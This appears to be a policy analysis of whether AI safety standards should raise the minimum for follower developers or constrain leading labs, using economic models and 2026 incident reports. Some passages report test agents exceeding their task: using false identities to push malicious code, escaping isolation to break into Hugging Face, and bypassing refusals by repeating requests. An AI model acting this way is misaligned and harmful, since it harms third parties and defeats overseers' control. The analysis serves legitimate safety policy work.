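A developer benefits from describing its product as powerful, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well models exploit known flaws. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported a step up from earlier models.

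Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. The improvement was therefore real but narrower than the announcement suggested.

This example undermines the floor-raising case's premise that useful practices already exist. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. There were therefore no adequate safeguards for slower developers to copy or for a committee to write into a standard. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. A committee that started work that April and took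 the full 36 months would finish in April 2029.

### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the test and took action against real people and organisations.

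AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with none of the 44 runs with the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits the view that new kinds of failure appear first at the leading developers, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

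The critics can also point out that the test's setup, with open internet access and disabled filters, was common practice among evaluators. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A standard written a year earlier might well have approved the same setup.

The incident also happened in a research setting, before any customer was involved. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside an organisation, as well as from people who misuse public products. A certificate that covers only a developer's public chatbot would offer no assurance about such agents.

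But ordinary good practice limited the damage. The maintainer reviewed the code properly, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI advised other organisations to get the basics of cybersecurity right and to require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains. Better basic security among potential victims can therefore reduce the harm from a leading developer's model, even if the developer changes nothing.

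Some of the leading developers' risk also comes from less prominent companies. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models were told they had no internet access for a cybersecurity test, but a configuration error had connected them. One outside partner had built all four tests. Checking a network connection before a test requires no new science, so a standard for evaluators could have helped.

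### How soon followers catch up

Followers usually reach the leaders' earlier capabilities within months. In its latest overall estimate, published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model, the lag was six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

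Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading developers also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out some of those models.

Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are similar or slightly longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether followers will match Mythos Preview's jump, so the narrowing may not last.

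Followers have been catching up faster than their spending would suggest. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If costs only halved every year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the budget would take more than three years to catch up. Followers may also learn from published methods, hire experienced staff or train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models.

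### What followers add to the risk

A follower that publishes its model's weights can't recall them, and AISI points out that publishing them also leaves the follower unable to monitor for misuse or ban users. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus 4.5.

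By late October, Epoch AI had reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but hadn't yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could use the fixes to find flaws that users' browsers still had. A model that can do this is dangerous well before it matches the leading developers' newest one.

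The number of people who can run a capable model also grows. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. More followers would mean more chances for a mistake even if each were as careful as a leader, and the safety ratings suggest that several are less careful.

Government oversight may leave out these developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far doesn't cover open ones. It also quoted defenders of openness, who said Hugging Face, which hosts models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang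 can.

### Whether the weakest, the total or the best matters

Counting companies isn't enough to show whose practice matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people can contribute to a shared benefit in several ways. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for turning individual contributions, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, into the amount *X* that everyone enjoys:

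- **Sum:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + …, so every contribution counts. Each factory that cuts its emissions makes the air a little cleaner.
- **Weakest link:** *X* = min(*xᵢ*), so only the smallest contribution counts. A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** *X* = max(*xᵢ*), so only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory finds a vaccine and shares it, the others' failures don't matter.

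Suppose an attacker would have to spend $200,000 to get round one AI developer's safeguards, $100,000 for another's and $5,000 for a third's. If all three models would serve the attacker's purpose, the attack costs $5,000. Doubling the cost of getting round the strongest safeguards to $400,000 would not change that, but raising the cost for the weakest to $50,000 would make the attack ten times as expensive.

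AI risks follow different rules, and the table gives a rough sorting.

| Risk or benefit | Whose practice matters | Closest rule | Effect of a higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The least secure company holding weights worth stealing | Weakest link | Large, if it reaches every such company |
| Misuse by a determined attacker | The developer of the least protected model that is capable enough | Weakest link | Small until it reaches nearly every such developer |
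| Everyday harm, such as leaked records or triage errors | Every developer and deployer | Sum | Grows with each company that improves |
| Loss of control of the most capable system | The company running that system | None of the three | None, unless that company was below the floor |
| Finding flaws in software that everyone uses | The company with the best tools | Best shot | Small |

The risk of model theft lies mostly with the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the most capable models, and when a follower releases its weights openly, there is no need to steal them. A security standard would therefore do little about theft if it improved only small labs. It would have to improve security at the least secure leader, or at a cloud provider that stores that leader's weights.

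The risk of misuse also depends partly on the combined effect of all developers' safeguards, because someone acting on impulse may give up when their usual chatbot refuses. Each developer that improves its safeguards stops some impulsive users, even if other developers do nothing.

The risk of losing control of the most capable system depends on the company that has it, however careful or careless that company is. This resembles a best-shot problem because one company determines the outcome. But under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, the outcome depends on the company that contributes most to safety, which may not be the company with the most capable system.

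The rules also affect whether companies will do their part or free ride, leaving others to provide the shared benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in experiments where participants moved in sequence. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. A participant who becomes the weakest link lowers the benefit for everyone, including themselves.

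That should make a security standard somewhat easier to spread than the earlier prisoner's dilemma suggests, because that example assumed each lab's tests add to a total. But this is true only if the weakest company shares in the loss. A developer that suffers little from attacks on strangers has little reason to stop being the weakest link.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage to its partners for defensive work. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, so at least one rival didn't leave that work to Anthropic, though we might expect other companies to do so under the best-shot rule.

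### A model of incidents

A simple model shows how the leaders' head start and the followers' numbers combine. It covers one dangerous capability, which the leaders have now and the followers will have after a lag. Let *h* be the expected number of serious incidents a year at all the leaders together, *n* the number of followers, *f* the expected number a year at each follower, and *L* the lag in years. Over a period of *T* years, the leaders have the capability the whole time and each follower has it for *T* − *L* years. If *T* is greater than *L*, the expected number of incidents is:

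*hT* + *nf*(*T* − *L*)

If *T* is no greater than *L*, no follower gets the capability in time and only *hT* remains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders together have a rate of 0.02 a year, each of six followers has a rate of 0.05 a year, the lag is nine months, and the period is three years.

- Leaders: 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 expected incidents.
- Followers: 6 × 0.05 × (3 − 0.75) = 0.675 expected incidents.

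The expected total over three years is 0.735 incidents, and followers account for 92% of it. A standard that halved *f* from the start would prevent 0.3375 expected incidents, or 46% of the total. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one in three years would fall from 52% to 33%.

These numbers strongly support the floor-raising case, even though every follower arrives late. Much of the result comes from assuming that followers are much less careful than leaders. If the leaders' rate of 0.02 covers three companies, each has a rate of about 0.007, so each follower is more than seven times as likely as a leader to have an incident in a given year. If followers were as careful as leaders, they would contribute 0.09 incidents, still more than the leaders' 0.06, because there are twice as many followers.

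Halving *f* is also optimistic, given what Responsible Care and ISO 14001 achieved. Cutting it by 10% would remove only 9% of expected incidents.

### How the result changes

The next table starts from the same inputs and changes one or two assumptions at a time. Where incidents differ in severity, an incident at a follower counts as one unit of harm.

| Assumption | Expected harm from leaders | Expected harm from followers | Share removed by halving *f* |
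|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 0.06 | 0.675 | 46% |
| The lag is two years | 0.06 | 0.30 | 42% |
| The period is one year | 0.02 | 0.075 | 39% |
| Defences stop 80% of followers' incidents | 0.06 | 0.135 | 35% |
| Followers are as careful as leaders | 0.06 | 0.09 | 30% |
| A leader's incident is 10 times as harmful | 0.60 | 0.675 | 26% |
| A leader's incident is 10 times as harmful, and defences stop 80% of followers' incidents | 0.60 | 0.135 | 9% |
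| A leader's incident is 100 times as harmful | 6.00 | 0.675 | 5% |
| Only the most capable system can cause the harm | 0.06 | 0 | 0% |

The lag matters little over three years. Even if followers took two years to catch up, halving their rate would remove 42% of the expected harm. Whether the lag is four months or eight is therefore one of the less important inputs, unless the period is very short.

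Severity matters much more. Leaders and followers contribute equally to the risk when a leader's incident is about 11 times as harmful as a follower's. Leaders' incidents could be worse because their models are more capable and they can run far more copies at once, but followers' could be worse because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. A leaked database and an engineered pandemic have little in common, so an assessor should estimate severity separately for each harm.

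Defences built during the lag make followers less dangerous. AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic's programme shows how they can use it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14%. The usual 90 days before a flaw is published had not passed, so the share should have risen later. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

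The 80% in the table is therefore a guess. It is probably too high for software that people rarely update, and it would also be too high for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. Where attackers have such an advantage, better practices at the developers behind the leaders remain valuable for longer.

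The lag also matters when the standard doesn't exist yet. Suppose a committee needs two years to finish one, and every follower then adopts it at once. The standard halves *f* only in the third year and prevents 0.15 expected incidents, or 20% of the total. If the committee needs three years, the standard prevents none in the period. So a standard written for one capability will usually arrive after the followers have reached that capability. A general requirement, such as testing every model without its filters before publishing the weights, could already be in force when a new danger appears.

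Partial adoption also weakens the result. If three of the six followers halve their rates and the others change nothing, the standard prevents 23% of expected incidents. This assumes each developer's incidents are independent of the others', as data leaks are. If the incidents come from determined attackers who switch to the other three followers' models, the standard may prevent none.

### When only the most capable system matters

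In the last row of the table, followers contribute none of the risk, so a higher floor removes none of it. Whether this row describes loss of control depends on what would make an uncontrolled system dangerous.

A system might be dangerous because it can outmatch every defence, including defences that use other AI systems. Only the most capable system at a given time could do that. A follower that built an equally capable system six months later would face defenders who had a better one. On this view the critics are right, and effort spent on followers would do more good if it were spent on the leaders.

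Alternatively, a system might be dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. Every developer that passed that level would add to the risk. Pilz and colleagues make this argument about models that nobody can control. Even if a leader recognised the danger and refused to deploy such a model, falling costs would let more and more companies build one, until somebody deployed it. The risk calculation would then have to include the follower term again, and that term could outweigh the leaders' term.

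Raising the minimum standard would help only if there were effective safety practices for other developers to adopt. Nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling a highly capable AI system, so the most useful clause in a standard might be a rule about when not to train or release a model. Developers behind the leaders would have to accept that rule even though they have less reputation to lose and more to gain by catching up.

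An assessor who is unsure can weight the two possibilities. Suppose 90% of the expected harm comes from dangers that only the most capable system poses, and the starting inputs describe the other 10%. Halving the followers' rate would then remove less than 5% of the total. If the proportions were reversed, it would remove about 41%.

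## What a higher floor does to leaders and new entrants

The model of incidents assumed that the followers would improve and the leaders would not change, but a standard for followers might change what the leaders do. With the starting inputs, halving the followers' incident rate prevents 0.3375 expected incidents over three years, and the leaders' rate would have to rise to more than six times its starting level to cancel that gain. If a leader's incident is 100 times as harmful as a follower's, a rise of less than 6% in the leaders' rate would cancel it.

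### How a minimum standard can affect the best products

Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary products and services. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland considered markets where buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Suppose three suppliers sell triage tools that look alike to hospitals. The tools are worth $40,000, $70,000 and $100,000 to a hospital and cost $30,000, $50,000 and $80,000 to supply. Hospitals will pay only the average value, $70,000, so the best supplier leaves rather than sell at a loss. The average value then falls to $55,000. If a minimum standard bars the worst tool, the average value of the other two is $85,000, which is enough for the best supplier to cover its costs and return.

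Leland found that a standard is most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality and sellers can improve it cheaply. He also warned that an industry that writes its own standard may set it too low or too high. He thought too high was more likely, because keeping competitors out raises the members' income.

Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) covers markets where buyers can see quality. Two firms first choose how good to make their products and then set prices. They prefer to differ in quality, because similar products lead to a price war. When a standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, the higher-quality firm improves too, to restore some of the gap. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so the higher-quality firm doesn't restore the whole gap. The products end up closer in quality, price competition increases, and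 buyers gain.

Tommaso Valletti showed in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) that this favourable result depends on how firms compete. In his model, where firms choose how much to sell and the total determines the price, a mild standard reduces the combined welfare of buyers and firms.

In one worked case, a standard forces the weaker firm to raise its quality by 58%. This assumes that buyers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, that development cost rises with the square of quality, and that each extra sale costs nothing.

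| Effect of the standard | Firms set prices | Firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the better product | Up 2% | Up 1% |
| Sales of the better product | Up 3% | Down 7% |
| Profit of the better firm | Down 19% | Down 37% |
| Total benefit to buyers and firms | Up 4% | Down 4% |

When firms set quantities, the better firm loses sales to its improved rival, so some buyers end up with the worse product. AI developers could set either prices or quantities. A developer with spare chips can serve any customer who accepts its price, while one that is short of chips has to decide how much to sell. In both cases, a large improvement at the bottom produces a very small one at the top. Ronnen's theory therefore gives little reason to expect that raising the floor will improve the leaders much.

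The theory gives even less reason to expect this for the dangers that worry the critics most. Ronnen's better firm improves because customers pay for a better product. A hospital will pay for accurate triage, but it gains almost nothing if the developer also checks whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. If nobody rewards that check, both firms will do only what the standard requires, unless conviction or fear of lawsuits leads one to do more. A leader that was doing less will rise to the minimum, and one that was already doing more has no new reason to go further. The leader may also have less money for voluntary precautions, since its profits fall in both columns.

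### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. The model has no customers. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

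A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and no disaster follows, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing anything below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

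We can add a minimum level of safety, *m*, to this model. If the follower has to meet it, the follower can overtake only if the leader's safety exceeds *m* + Δ. With a minimum of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.7 without losing, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. If only the leader has to meet the minimum, it must choose at least 0.4. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%.

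| Who meets the minimum of 0.4 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 40% |
| Both teams | 30% | 30% |
| Only the follower | 30% | 30% |
| Only the leader | 90% | 40% |

The third row is probably the best theoretical argument for raising the floor. The standard doesn't constrain the leader, but it makes the leader safer by removing the worry that a rival will win by cutting corners. The argument answers the critics only if the follower can't avoid the standard.

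The last row matches an objection to the same call for AI safety standards that Cihon commented on. Another commenter argued that developers would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, so working through its clauses would distract them. Worse, the commenter said, standards could slow the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible win the race. Someone who works on standards replied that the leaders will have plenty of resources and, under public scrutiny, will want to be seen to lead on standards too. That may explain why leaders would sign up to a standard, but a rival who ignores it could still overtake them.

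The size of the lead matters more. In the last column of the table, the leader already chooses a safety level of 0.6, so a minimum of 0.4 doesn't require it to change anything. A real developer that is four months ahead of its nearest careless rival can likewise follow a standard that delays each model by two weeks and stay ahead. If its closest rival is only a week behind, the standard has to cover that rival too.

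The model simplifies a lot, since real companies release one system after another, with no single finish line, and some precautions also make products more reliable. Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, may still matter for standards. A standard that makes developers publish detailed capability scores could therefore intensify the race. Publishing how well their safeguards work wouldn't carry the same risk.

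### Standards that the leaders are writing for themselves

Several efforts to cover the leaders began in 2026, partly because of an incident that OpenAI describes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site that nobody had instructed them to attack.

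**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI.** In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to proceed without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

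*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It is patterned on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, the law requires most brokerage firms to join, and a federal agency supervises it. The three companies have not said what enforcement powers the new authority would have, and nothing announced so far would require a rival to join.

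In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside audits and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

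The companies agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The government task force that negotiated the dates had already told the companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

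On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global standards for the most capable models. They would cover how to measure AI's part in developing its own successors, when a person must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. National safety institutes would take part, with CAISI coordinating. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that the standards would not be licences or require approval before release, and that each government would decide whether to write them into law.

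According to an OpenAI official cited in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), the reporting rules would cover incidents during testing as well as after release. Curi also reports that American and Chinese officials had just discussed telling each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. They would need a shared severity scale to do that, and this may be the proposal's best chance of affecting Chinese developers.

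On 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to develop safety practices with the leading companies. The institute thinks progress has outpaced several existing practices, especially because risks now appear while a model is still in development. It isn't trying to impose requirements, though the results could later inform formal standards. It also couldn't impose them, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

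| Effort | Whom it would cover | Stage in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and any others that join | Planned | Not announced |
| White House commitment | Six American companies | First deadlines on 31 December | None announced |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developers of the most capable models worldwide | Proposed | Left to each government |
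| British programme | Companies that choose to take part | Work has begun | None |

These efforts weaken the claim that standards can't reach the leaders. The White House commitment took about four months from signature to its last deadline, while a typical ISO standard takes three years. The companies are also working on dangers that the formal standards barely mention, such as models that misbehave during development. But none of the four efforts is a consensus standard yet, so the critics are still right about ISO and CEN-CENELEC standards. The leaders' practices might enter those standards later.

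A standard can also cover the leaders without constraining them. Under the White House commitment, each company writes its own minimum internal standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums. The requirement for an outside auditor and a board committee is more promising, because auditing is a weak point of most safety frameworks. It also applies to Meta and xAI, two of the large American developers with the weakest safety scores. If an auditor's finding caused a company to delay or change a model, that would be good evidence that the commitment works.

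The signatories include many of one another's closest rivals, but not DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. In the race model, the American companies can take precautions that delay them by less than their lead over those four developers, provided that they all take them. Without enforcement, each has to trust the others to do so.

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to reach an enforceable agreement. A promise by competitors to delay a model could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and sharing test results could reveal commercial secrets. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter cooperation. He proposes new laws or official guidance to protect genuine safety work. He lists standard-setting among the useful forms of cooperation because it raises the baseline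 and makes companies easier to compare and audit. An agreement on how to test models should be easier to defend legally than one on when to release them, but a release agreement would probably do more to slow a race.

### When the floor becomes the ceiling

A company that meets a recognised standard can easily defend its safety practices to its board, its customers and the courts. Its safety staff may then find it harder to get money for anything the standard doesn't require. For example, a standard set at SaferAI's median score of 18% would raise Cohere's score by 10 points, but Anthropic's would fall by almost half if it decided the standard was enough.

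The evidence that a floor leads leaders to do less is suggestive at best. Cleaner chemical plants may have relaxed their efforts after joining Responsible Care. The leading AI developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, but they did so without a consensus standard on pausing, so leaders can evidently retreat even when there is no floor. A standard with even a modest rule on when to pause might have limited how far they went.

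Under the rule in *T.J. Hooper*, matching the rest of the industry isn't a sufficient defence, so leaders have some reason to keep doing more. A liability shield like the one in the Illinois bill would weaken that incentive. Legislators could instead treat compliance as one piece of evidence that a company took care.

Drafters can also reduce the danger by making a standard's limits obvious. The standard could require each company to list the serious risks it found that the standard doesn't cover, and what it did about them. A leader that did nothing would have to put that in writing. An assessor can test for a ceiling effect by listing a leader's precautions before the leader adopts the standard and checking a year later whether it has dropped any.

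### When a voluntary standard displaces a law

A weak standard can do harm if it leads legislators to think they no longer need to act. Suppose a law would cut a risk by 40% and has a 30% chance of passing, for an expected cut of 12%. A voluntary standard would cut the risk by 5%, and the law would replace the standard if it passed. If the standard lowers the law's chances to 20%, the expected cut is (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 5%), which is also 12%, so the standard has achieved nothing. If the law's chances fall only to 25%, the expected cut is almost 14%, so the standard is worth having.

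The White House commitment gives critics some support. Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. But Trump opposed legislation before the companies signed, so the commitment didn't cause his opposition. The history of the Standards Authority also suggests that companies turned to a voluntary body after a plan with federal oversight failed. Still, once such a body exists, opponents of a law can cite it as a reason to wait.

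Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including one on the independence of AI auditors, but supporting a law in general is easier than accepting a particular clause. A better test of OpenAI's position will be whether it still lobbies for mandatory rules after the Standards Authority opens.

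Britain is working on voluntary measures and legislation at the same time. On the day the AI Security Institute published its voluntary programme, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at strengthening a cybersecurity bill to cover AI risks, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Ministers haven't settled the details, so it is too early to say whether the voluntary work will help or delay the law. Standards can make legislation easier by providing tested methods for it to refer to, as the EU intends with its harmonised standards.

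### When the cost keeps out small labs

Much of the work of meeting a standard costs about the same whatever the size of the company. The imaginary 40-person lab spent $110,000 in its first year, or 1.25% of its staff costs. At the same average pay, that work would cost a five-person lab 10% of its staff costs, while ten times as much work would cost a developer with 4,000 staff only 0.125%.

If the cost of meeting the standard drives competitors out, the remaining firms may have less reason to improve. In the worked case where firms set prices, the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs once the standard reaches about twice the quality it would have chosen. It leaves, and the better firm becomes a monopolist. The monopolist's product is about 1% worse than before the standard, and its price is 16% higher.

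Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made a similar accusation in September, writing that the leading American labs were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As The Straits Times reports, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere's low SaferAI score gives it a commercial reason to resist a demanding standard. But Leland's warning about industries that write their own rules supports his concern, and the three companies planning the Standards Authority are among Cohere's largest competitors.

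Lehane's answer is to apply mandatory safety rules only to the few well-funded labs that build the most capable models, exempting startups and small developers. This removes most of the entry cost, but like the size thresholds in the state laws, it also exempts most of the companies that a higher floor is meant to improve.

Drafters could instead match the requirements to what a model can do. A five-person lab that adapts someone else's model to read soil samples would need only basic security controls, like those in Cyber Essentials, at a cost of about £1,900. A five-person lab that releases a model capable of serious cyberattacks would need to test it properly, and if it couldn't afford the tests, it shouldn't release the model. In the race model, keeping such a lab out can reduce the danger, because the leader tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams, and a smaller lead leaves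 less room for precautions. When teams' capabilities are spread at random over a range, the leader's average lead over the second-best team is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The remaining cost to small labs is low enough that someone else could pay it. Covering the full $110,000 for each of 100 small labs would take $11 million, about a ninth of the value of the model usage Anthropic committed to its partners for defensive work.
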